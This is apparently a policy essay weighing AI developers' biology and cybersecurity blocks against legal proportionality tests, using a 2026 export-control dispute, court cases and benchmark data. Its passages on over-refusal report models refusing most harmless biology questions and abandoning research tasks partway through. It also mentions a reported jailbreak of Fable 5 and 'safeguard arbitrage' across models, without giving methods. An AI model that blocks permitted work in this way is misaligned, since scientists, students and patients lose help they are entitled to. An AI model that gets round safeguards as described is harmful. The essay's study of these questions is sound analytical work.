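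The developer has to measure what a block adds to the defences it already has. Under the Siracusa Principles, a derogation is not strictly required where ordinary measures would be adequate. An AI company's ordinary measures include using a narrow classifier, training the model to refuse, and closing accounts that show signs of misuse. Suppose these stop 90 of every 100 dangerous attempts, and a blanket block would stop 6 of the remaining 10. The finding should then count 6 attempts as the block's benefit, not 96. Anthropic had a narrow biology classifier before June but published no estimate of how many dangerous requests the classifier was missing.

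The finding should give a specific reason for rejecting each milder measure, as the European court did in *Lawless* when it considered ordinary trials. The developer can cite lack of time to build a narrower classifier if it also estimates how long the work would take. The Siracusa Principles require states to set the procedure for declaring an emergency before one arises. A developer could likewise keep a template for the finding ready, since an incident may leave only hours to act.

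### The export-control order of June 2026

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to a telephone call on 11 June, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models were also a concern. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Early on 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline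 by 10 p.m.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later denied to Congress that the order was based on a telephone call. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

The letter warned of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, Freifeld reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But it gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The department had named a threat, which answered the first of the five questions, but had not answered the second. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found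 some public support for the fear, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Officials later gave more reasons, many of them about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Anthropic said the jailbreak was not serious. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official complained that the company's response had damaged trust.

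There was also an older dispute over the earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. These may have been good reasons to limit Mythos 5 abroad, but weaker reasons to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. A separate written finding for each model would have made that difference clear.

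The order covered foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving them access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". The restriction grew twice, first from intelligence services in a few countries to all foreigners, and then to all users. One could defend the first expansion, since a spy can open an account from a friendly country, but the second protected nobody and happened only because there was no nationality check.

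It is also doubtful that the law covers remote use of a model. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department did not treat remote access to software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

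Anthropic's main objection was that the bypass had revealed nothing special, because weaker public models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 outside cybersecurity specialists supported the general point in a letter covered by ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". This was their professional judgement rather than a test result, and many of them use AI models in their own work.

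The government's best reply is that the particular flaws hardly mattered, because someone had got past the safeguards within days and Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also concedes that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the government would need evidence that the reported bypass, or one like it, could unlock those stronger abilities, and it has published none. Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one. On the public record, the order would fail the Siracusa standard for derogations, because it rested on a potential danger. It might pass the *Lawless* standard if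 the department held secret evidence that a court could examine.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the factual basis for the order and the technical evaluations behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. A finding of necessity would have answered nearly all of these questions. In July, Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order, because orders issued by letter do not require such review. Kessler added that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses the risks of models. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had before and after the order and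 agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, although it is not clear when they reached that view.

The department's letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, though only for those partners. Four days later the department ended the controls on both models, after what Miller (2026) described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a review of national security concerns. Under the withdrawal letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a licence was "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier and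 offered the government expanded early access to future models.

Anthropic announced no nationality check when it restored Fable 5 worldwide. That makes sense if the real worry was the jailbreak, but in that case a rule about foreigners was the wrong measure from the start. Demanding a fix within a few days would have been milder and more direct. Kessler also told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. The order may have been a useful warning, but the Siracusa Principles forbid states from using a restriction for any purpose other than its prescribed one.

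### The futility argument

If rival models will answer the same question, a block may inconvenience honest users without stopping dishonest ones. Anthropic used this argument against the government's order, and critics can use it against the company's own biology block.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, give the argument some support. They wrote 542 prompts to measure whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. They observe that some models freely provide high-risk information while others refuse ordinary science. They also warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which a person uses several models to exploit differences between companies' rules. One company's block may then fail even if no single rival would give all the help the person wants.

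The argument's strength depends on what rival models can do. Suppose that, of 100 trained teams trying to make a weapon, 4 would succeed with the best unrestricted rival and 7 with Fable 5. A perfect block on Fable 5 would then prevent 3 successes, or none if an unrestricted rival caught up. A finding should therefore compare the blocked model with the best alternative a determined person could get, including models that anyone can download, because developers cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

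Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on a similar comparison, "capability gain", which is low if weaker, widely available tools can do the same thing. It could apply this measure to its own blocks. A question about symptoms would score close to zero, so blocking it did almost nothing for safety. A request to design a new protein might score much higher, given how far Mythos 5.1 exceeded the field's usual success rate. That result supports the claim that the strongest model gives help that is hard to find elsewhere, although skill at designing useful proteins is only indirect evidence of skill at making weapons.

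Such a lead may not last. The cybersecurity specialists judged Chinese models to be "only months behind the best American models". If the same is true in biology, a block gives governments and laboratories some months, which are worth having if they use them to strengthen other defences. The finding should list the rival models that the developer is watching, because the finding's reasons no longer apply once an unrestricted rival catches up.

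Companies can also use futility as an excuse. If each waits for the others, none will block anything, even where a common block would make everyone safer. Marshall and colleagues want an industry-wide minimum standard for this reason. The largest American developers already take some precautions. Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI rates its GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and that Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro. A company may reasonably go first in the hope that others will follow, but it should admit in its finding that the benefit depends on them.

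### Evidence on biological uplift

The case for any biology block depends on uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the other sources they have. Marshall and colleagues summarise a preregistered randomised trial that measured uplift in novices. Participants attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with a language model and some without, and the investigators did not know who had which. The investigators found no statistically significant overall uplift from mid-2025 models, but so few people in either group completed the whole procedure that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models seemed to help with some individual steps.

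The trial suggests that good explanations did not make up for a lack of laboratory skill, at least in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about Fable 5, which came out a year later, or about teams that already have that skill.

Anthropic's newer tests, the rice-blast exercise and the trial of catastrophe scenarios, used Mythos 5 but tested only plans on paper. To measure the danger behind the June block, Anthropic would have needed a single trial with trained people, a current model, a comparison group and real laboratory work, and it published no such trial. Marshall and colleagues point out that these studies are slow, expensive and ethically constrained, so a developer about to release a model cannot realistically wait for one. It can run quicker tests, such as comparing how well the model and human experts solve laboratory problems. But these tests measure the model's knowledge, and the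 trial with novices suggests that such knowledge may not translate into results in the laboratory.

AI tools other than language models also pose dangers. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus. They also cite researchers who warn that developers often release specialised biology models without basic safety assessments. Blocking a general-purpose model like Fable 5 does not restrict those tools, although it may deny an inexperienced person help in using them.

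On this evidence, Anthropic could have written a defensible finding in June that it needed to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. It had signs of interest from well-resourced groups, a model that might be close to its higher danger threshold, and a plausible claim that no rival offered the same help. An informed outsider could reasonably infer a danger from those facts, though not prove one. Anthropic had no comparable evidence for school biology and questions about symptoms. It could have justified blocking them only by showing that its classifier could not yet separate them from the dangerous subjects and estimating how long a fix would take.

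## Drawing the scope and the exemptions

After showing that a block is necessary, a developer must still decide how far it should reach. If Anthropic had shown in June 2026 that it needed to restrict virology, it could have stopped every question about viruses, only those about laboratory methods, or only those from people it hadn't checked. The legal principle for this choice is least restrictive means, which calls for the mildest measure that works about as well as stricter ones. Courts have applied this principle, or something close to it, in cases on quarantine and detention, and some of the measures they struck down have clear parallels in AI.

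### Four ways to narrow a block

A developer can limit a block by topic, by level of practical detail, by user, and by what happens to a request once the classifier stops it.

Restrictions defined by topic are the easiest to announce, but they are crude because dangerous and harmless questions share topics. The BioTIER benchmark by Marshall and colleagues includes test questions on 24 themes that a model should always be willing to discuss. Ten of these themes, including virology and bioweapons, are close to the dangerous material. For example, a history student may need to know why states banned biological weapons, and a good answer would not help anyone build one.

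Practical detail often separates the two kinds of question better. A model can explain how bird flu adapts to people without giving a laboratory procedure for adapting it. The developer can apply this limit to answers as well as requests, which helps because a vague question may still draw out a precise method. Practical detail is a less reliable guide to what experts find useful, since a trained team may already know the procedure and gain more from an idea about which experiment to try. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models do. That policy is easier to defend if the developer is worried about experts rather than novices.

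Under a limit by user, a model answers a vaccine laboratory but refuses a stranger who sends the same words. It is the only one of the four limits that helps when the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose. It also requires verifying who the user is, since anyone can claim to be a doctor.

The mildest response to a request in a restricted area is to answer it with a warning, such as a notice that staff may review the conversation. Falling back to a less capable model is harsher, and refusing is harsher still. How much fallback affects the user depends on the gap between the two models, which matters far less for a question about a blood test than for protein design.

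Developers can go further than refusal and leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is much harder to undo than a classifier, which a developer can switch off in a day, because restoring the missing knowledge would require training the model again. Leaving material out therefore suits only what the developer expects to withhold from almost everyone for good.

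These limits can compensate for one another. A developer that can't yet define a restricted topic narrowly could keep the definition broad and make the response mild, for instance by answering with a warning and reviewing the traffic afterwards. Anthropic did some of this in June when it chose fallback over refusal in its apps.

### Four scopes for biology

The table compares four possible blocks on biology, from widest to narrowest. The first resembles the block at Fable 5's launch, and the second resembles what remained after Anthropic narrowed it in August.

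| Scope of the block | Honest users it stops | Dangerous users it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| All biology | Pupils, patients, doctors, drug designers, virologists | People who disguise a request as another subject |
| Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design | Drug designers, toxicologists, virologists | People who disguise research as medicine or coursework |
| Detailed dual-use methods, such as engineering viruses | Mainly vaccine and virus researchers | Trained teams that need ideas more than methods |
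| A short list of catastrophic topics | A few biosecurity specialists | Trained teams whose requests look like ordinary research |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that these blocks would stop 96, 95, 90 and 55 of every 100 dangerous requests. Under the least restrictive means test, a developer able to enforce the second block could not justify the first, because the second works almost as well and doesn't restrict pupils, patients or doctors. The test is less help in choosing between the third and the fourth. The fourth, the short list, is far milder, but it lets through 35 more dangerous requests in every 100, so it doesn't work about as well. The developer then has to weigh the third block's extra protection against its burden on vaccine researchers.

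A developer may also be unable to enforce the scope it wants. If its classifier confuses blood tests with toxicology, a block on toxicology will stop some questions about blood tests even if the policy allows them. The developer should record both the scope it wants and the scope it can enforce, because better engineering could remove the difference.

Anthropic began with something close to the short list. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections along with Claude Opus 4, as the technology vendor IntuitionLabs recounts. Anthropic described these protections as narrowly aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and expected Claude to refuse requests only on a very narrow set of topics. Its main worry was that the model would help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A short list works fairly well against such people, because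 they have to ask for the steps they don't know. By June 2026 Anthropic was also worried about experts, whom a short list does little to stop. Worry about a new kind of user can therefore justify a wider scope even if the subject is the same, but only for the extra topics that user would ask about. For example, worry about well-funded experts doesn't justify blocking questions about blood test results, because those experts don't need a model to explain them.

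### The three BioTIER tiers

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sort biology into three tiers and recommend an access rule for each.

The most dangerous tier, Catastrophe Avoidance, covers a very small share of biology. It includes protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens, detailed guidance on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and assessments of whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic. Under the proposal, developers would remove this material from training data, and models would refuse to provide it to anyone except specially vetted researchers who test whether the removal worked.

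The middle tier, biomedical dual-use research of concern (DURC), includes detailed methods for engineering viruses, measuring the amount of a pathogen, and passaging (growing a pathogen through repeated generations). These methods have notable potential for misuse, but scientists also need them. Ordinary users would get a refusal, while verified scientists supervised by their institutions would get an answer.

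Models should answer everything in the third tier, Related Biology. It contains harmless subjects and also general or widely known information about risky ones.

An additional label marks questions about select agents, which are dangerous pathogens and toxins under special government controls. A developer could use it to keep blocking these questions even for verified scientists. A laboratory might then get help with engineering viruses in general but not with a particular regulated virus.

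The scheme has a practical advantage over a list of topics because it can put two questions about the same virus in different tiers. It also discourages developers from relying on alarming words, since some questions in the restricted tiers name no pathogen and some in the permitted tier are openly about bioweapons.

The boundaries between the tiers are still matters of expert judgement. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and reviewers had to agree on each one, but Marshall and colleagues accept that borderline cases may remain. They also tested each question on its own, so their results don't show whether the tiers would stop a team that splits a dangerous project into twenty ordinary questions, each in the permitted tier. A developer worried about such teams would need to look for patterns across an account's requests. Widening the list of blocked topics until it caught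 all twenty questions would bring back something like the June block.

The June block was far too wide by the BioTIER standard, since it blocked most requests in the tier that models should always answer. The block that remained in August was closer to the standard, but it still covered all molecular design, much of which is unrelated to pathogens.

### When a restriction is a last resort

The European Court of Human Rights' *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) gives the clearest account of how an authority must consider milder measures. In 1994 doctors discovered that Eie Enhorn had HIV and had unknowingly infected a younger man. A county medical officer instructed him to tell sexual partners about the infection, use a condom, limit his drinking and keep his medical appointments. He missed five appointments within two months. In February 1995 a Swedish court ordered him into hospital isolation for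 up to three months, and the courts kept extending the order until December 2001. He repeatedly ran away, so he was confined for only about a year and a half of that time.

The European court set two main conditions for confining someone to stop a disease. The disease must be dangerous to the public, and confinement must be a last resort, used only after the authorities have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. HIV met the first condition. On the second, Sweden described voluntary measures it had tried before February 1995, but gave no example of a milder measure it had considered in the nearly seven years after that. The medical officer had said that Enhorn needed to see a psychiatrist, yet the instructions had never required it. Nothing indicated that he had infected anyone during his long periods at large. The judges unanimously found that Sweden had violated his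 right to liberty. The Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient* reports that the World Health Organization similarly accepts compulsory isolation for drug-resistant tuberculosis only after all voluntary measures have failed.

To satisfy *Enhorn*, a developer would have to name the narrower scopes it had considered and explain why each was inadequate. A general statement that narrower safeguards were inadequate would not be enough. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison when it extended the block, since a classifier that failed in June may have a much better successor by September.

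The last-resort standard, like the one for derogations, is too strict for most AI blocks. But unlike the Swedish doctors, a developer can test milder measures without exposing anyone to the danger, by running a narrower classifier on past requests and counting what it would have missed. Anthropic already keeps its customers' traffic for 30 days, so this comparison seems feasible.

### Cordons in the wrong place

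*Jew Ho v. Williamson et al* (Circuit Court, N.D. California, 1900) concerned a quarantine of San Francisco's Chinatown. In May 1900 the city's board of health attributed nine deaths there to bubonic plague and closed off 12 blocks, where about 10,000 people lived. Jew Ho ran a grocery inside the cordon, and customers from the rest of the city could no longer reach it. He denied ever being exposed to plague, and the board offered little in reply except its belief that he was Chinese and lived in the district.

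Judge Morrow held that the cordon was unreasonable because it would not work. Health authorities normally isolated the infected house first, to confine the disease to as few people as possible. The board had instead shut thousands of people in together and let them mix freely, which was more likely to spread plague than contain it. Two or three of the 12 blocks had had no suspected cases.

He also found the cordon discriminatory. Its terms covered everyone in the district, but the line ran behind certain houses to leave out residents who were not Chinese. Two of the excluded addresses were on Jew Ho's block.

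The judge said that a health board should act even on a suspicion of plague. He personally doubted that plague had reached the city, but he left that question to the board. Plague had in fact arrived by March. His mistake doesn't weaken his reasoning about the cordon, because a real epidemic would have made confining the sick with the healthy more dangerous. His order ended the general quarantine but let the board isolate any place it had reason to believe was infected.

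The argument about effectiveness applies only partly to AI. People asking about blood tests don't become more dangerous because a classifier blocks them along with people asking about viruses. But restricting school biology is much like quarantining city blocks without a suspected case. Wide restrictions also encourage evasion. Some residents of Chinatown hid their sick and dead from the authorities. Similarly, researchers whom a classifier keeps blocking may move to a model with weaker safeguards, where the first developer can't watch for misuse.

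A measure can also fail because it misses people who pose the same danger. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament allowed the British government to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. Nine current or former detainees challenged this in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the 2004 case that Lord Sumption later relied on in *Bank Mellat*. Lord Bingham accepted, "not without misgiving", that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. That judgement depended on predicting what people around the world might do, and he thought ministers and Parliament were better placed than courts to make it.

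Lord Bingham was much less deferential about the measure. The power did not cover British suspects, although by intelligence estimates more than a thousand people from the UK had attended training camps in Afghanistan within five years. It also let foreign suspects go free if they left the country, and one had gone to France. Lord Bingham found this hard to reconcile with the claim that they were a serious threat. A milder measure was also available. A tribunal had released one detainee on bail, on condition that he stay at home with an electronic tag, telephone a security company five times a day and use no computer. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not prevent terrorist activity.

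He said these faults arose because the government had used an immigration power to address a security problem. The House of Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the rights to liberty and to freedom from discrimination, according to LCCSA's *A (FC) & Ors v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a summary from an association of London criminal lawyers.

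The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had much the same fault, since it used a rule about foreigners to deal with a jailbreak. A topic block can have a similar gap if a user can get the forbidden help by presenting the request as a programming task, or by using another of the developer's models with the same ability. The gap matters less if the other model is much weaker, because that model is less dangerous.

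Exposing a gap may only lead the authority to restrict more people. *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), a case note, describes how the ruling led to the Prevention of Terrorism Act of March 2005, which let the government restrict suspects of any nationality. A developer that learns of a gap in its block might likewise extend the block to its older models. Lord Bingham quoted an American judge, Robert Jackson, who saw a benefit in making officials apply a rule to everyone, because they then face more political resistance than if they could pick out a few people. A block on biology avoids that resistance because most customers hardly notice it.

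The case also shows why the written scope of a restriction matters. The detention power was worded broadly enough to cover supporters of the Basque group ETA, who had no connection with the emergency. The government's lawyer promised not to use it against them, but Lord Bingham did not accept that a person's liberty should depend on "implication, concession and undertaking". A developer that means to block only advanced research should write a rule that covers only that, rather than rely on its staff or its classifier to apply a broader rule narrowly.

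### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now lift some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. At Anthropic, approved users get Mythos, the less restricted counterpart of Fable. At launch, Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5 and planned a broader programme "soon". The health-technology publication HLTH (2026) reported that selected biology researchers also had access.

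On 1 September, Anthropic announced that it had developed a broader biology programme with the US government for Mythos 5.1 and would soon open enrolment to scientists. Access was still by invitation that month, according to IntuitionLabs. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, researchers could apply through what Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* calls the Life Sciences Verification Program, while security teams apply through a separate Cyber Verification Program. Dividing the programmes by subject is a sensible limit, because a laboratory that needs help with viruses has no obvious need for help with cyberattacks.

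OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. An institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI reviews its biosafety and security controls, its governance and its intended use of the model. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

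OpenAI's application form, *Trusted access for life sciences*, lists approved uses that include developing medicines and vaccines, analysing genomes, supporting laboratory research and improving biosafety. They also include regulatory work, scientific education supervised by an institution, and "life-sciences diligence", presumably investors' checks before buying into a biotechnology company. Applicants must confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, such as anonymous channels, and basic controls against misuse by staff.

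Like the rule that Marshall and colleagues recommend, OpenAI's rule gives approved scientists the middle tier and keeps the most dangerous material blocked. This is better than removing every safeguard for anyone who passes a check, because someone who steals an approved scientist's password gets help with dual-use research but not with turning it into a weapon.

Vetting has other weaknesses. Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share or fake credentials, that oversight varies between institutions, and that intentions are harder to verify than identity. The last problem is especially serious for a block like Anthropic's, which was aimed mainly at well-funded teams of experts. Such a team may have a real laboratory, real qualifications and a plausible research plan, so it can pass a check more easily than most honest students. Vetting is more useful against novices, because they seldom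 have an institution behind them. Against experts, the developer has to rely more on monitoring approved users and blocking their access to the most dangerous topics.

### Do exemptions cure an overbroad block?

An exemption helps only people who know about it, qualify for it and can wait for a decision. Exemptions were never a realistic answer to the June block on everyday biology. A patient who wants a blood test explained will not apply for one, and a developer could not process millions of applications. Vetting applicants suits a block on advanced research much better, because most of the people affected are professionals whose employers can vouch for them.

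An exemption also puts the burden of proof on the people seeking it. In *Jew Ho*, the judge freed everyone and required the board to have a reason for isolating any particular place, rather than keeping the cordon and letting residents leave once they had shown that they were healthy. Narrowing a block likewise puts the burden on whoever imposes it, while vetted access leaves the block in place and requires users to show that they are harmless. Vetted access can be fair where the danger is high and text alone can't separate good requests from bad ones. It is harder to defend where a better classifier could separate them.

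The terms of the exemptions also matter, because a developer can use them to spare favoured users from a block, much as San Francisco drew its cordon to leave out certain houses. OpenAI's terms favour established institutions. A university or a drug company will usually have an account representative, a misconduct policy and staff who manage security. A two-person start-up may have none of these, and an independent researcher has no colleagues who could use an anonymous channel for reporting misconduct. An investment firm might qualify under the list of approved uses, while a student working alone would not.

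Favouring large laboratories is defensible because people who work in them have colleagues who may notice a dangerous project and a safety committee that can stop it. Marshall and colleagues recommend institutional oversight for the same reason. But the protection comes from the oversight, which a small laboratory can sometimes get from another institution. A university's biosafety committee could supervise a start-up's project, for example. A developer that accepted such arrangements would exclude fewer harmless people without giving up much protection.

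Payment is harder to justify as a condition, because a contract with OpenAI doesn't make a laboratory safer. A contract may help the company identify the customer and enforce its terms, but a free agreement could do the same. The published terms don't set a price for special access, so the preference is for existing customers, most of whom presumably pay.

Anthropic has made its ordinary products cheaper for scientists, but they must still qualify separately for a model without the biology block. *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, with the better kind costing $15 a month. The *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to academic and nonprofit institutions worldwide, and a laboratory can buy a single seat, which shows that the company can deal with very small groups. The separate AI for Science programme gives researchers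 free credits, but Anthropic specifies that these are for its "standard model suite".

The strongest evidence of a preference for American organisations comes from June, when the government chose to let a set of them have Mythos 5 back while Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to other domestic and international partners. That decision concerned cybersecurity more than biology. The later biology programme is weaker evidence. Anthropic developed it in partnership with the US government, which could make approval easier for an American laboratory, but the government's role could equally have been to advise on how to spot dangerous applicants.

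In *A v Secretary of State*, Lord Bingham cited the European court's rule that a state needs "very weighty reasons" to treat people differently solely because of their nationality. Anthropic has some reason to consider countries, since it has linked several cases of misuse to researchers associated with hostile states. That could justify closer checks on laboratories with ties to a particular weapons programme, but not turning away a vaccine laboratory in Denmark or Kenya. A nationality check would also miss an American citizen who worked for a hostile state.

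Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company was building up its own drug research, which had moved beyond computer evaluations. Anthropic is thus deciding which other drug developers may use its strongest model for biology. Nothing suggests that it has turned away a competitor for this reason, but a rejected applicant could reasonably suspect it.

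A developer can reduce all of these problems by tying each condition of access to a particular risk. Secure storage of pathogens, supervision by a safety committee and a record of who uses the account all make misuse harder. An existing contract and a head office in the United States do much less, and a developer that requires either should explain what danger it prevents. The conditions should also be ready when the block starts. Anthropic had its block in place on the first day in June, but in September most biologists who needed an exemption still had no way to apply.

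## Counting and weighing the cost of over-blocking

The last of the four proportionality questions is whether a block does more harm than good. To answer it, a developer must find out how many harmless requests the block stops, who sends them and what those people lose, then weigh that loss against a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. The counting is easier, and outside testers did a good deal of it in 2026.

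### How a low average can hide a total loss

An average like Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions can be accurate even if one profession can no longer use the product. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day, 20,000 of them from working biologists, and the classifier stops all 20,000 and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is just under 3%, even though biologists cannot use the model at all.

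*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports roughly this pattern in independent tests of Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI also scored the model twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

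Judging by the two GPQA scores, a student whose GPQA-style questions fell back to Opus 4.8 probably lost little, because the older model could answer most of them. Most benchmarks count refusals, so they overstate the loss to people who get a decent answer from another model.

Research tasks fared worse. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks the day the model was released in September. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one therapeutics benchmark and refused every task that required a long series of steps. It never refused work on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write routine analysis scripts. But it refused some work on the human genome, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. A single refusal rate for "biology users" would therefore not show how differently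 the same block affected a zebrafish geneticist and a clinical geneticist.

Refusal rates also depended on the harness, the program that lets a model run commands and open files. On one LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. A user without a fallback model can lose that work.

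Long tasks also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that one refusal ends an entire automated chain of protein-design steps. If a classifier has an independent 5% chance of stopping each harmless step, a 20-step task will finish only 36% of the time. A developer that counts stopped requests would record one false positive for a failed task, although the researcher lost all 20 steps.

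### Why nearly every stopped request is harmless

The share of stopped requests that are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful. Suppose 1 biology request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier stops 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier stops 99 of them. It also stops 5% of the other 9,999,900, or about 500,000. So only about 1 in 5,050 stopped requests is harmful.

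Even a better classifier would stop mostly harmless requests. If it caught every harmful request, it would stop only one more per 10 million requests. If its false-positive rate fell from 5% to 0.75%, an 85% cut like the one Anthropic reported in August, it would let through 425,000 more harmless requests per 10 million. That is a large gain for users, but only about 1 in 760 stopped requests would be harmful.

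The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a guess, and the true rate may be much lower. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a misuse report in which Anthropic outlined the five biology cases it disclosed in September. Five is very few for a company with so many users, but the count includes only attempts that Anthropic caught and chose to describe, and one case may involve hundreds of requests. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, the same classifier would block about 505,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it blocked.

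Stopping 5,050 requests may still be reasonable if 5,049 people lose a minute each and the remaining person would have started an epidemic. But at a ratio like this, a stopped request is almost worthless as evidence against the person who sent it.

### What BioTIER measured

Developers rarely publish their classifiers' error rates, so outsiders have to estimate them with benchmarks. For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues gave 542 expert-written prompts to 52 models from ten developers, and ran each prompt ten times. Of these, 398 belong to the two tiers that a model should refuse to answer for ordinary users, and 144 to the tier that it should always answer. Three smaller AI models voted on whether each reply contained the requested content, and a reply that did counted as an answer even if it included warnings.

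The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. Most answered over 98% of the harmless ones. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models, which also refused the largest share of the hazardous prompts. The two strictest models refused harmless prompts mainly on themes close to dangerous material, rather than across biology in general.

Refusal behaviour changes after release because developers keep adjusting their safeguards. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives the first results. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. The newly released model answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous prompts.

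| Model and time of test (2026) | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first study | 5.6% | about 98% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.7, first study | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first study | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
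| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |

Opus 5.5 answered about 54 of 144 harmless prompts in the first of these runs and about 82 in the second, so nearly a third of its mistaken refusals disappeared within a week. SecureBio traced the change to the screening system around the model, which suggests that Anthropic had adjusted its classifiers. The refusals that disappeared had added no protection that this test could detect, so that part of the over-blocking was avoidable.

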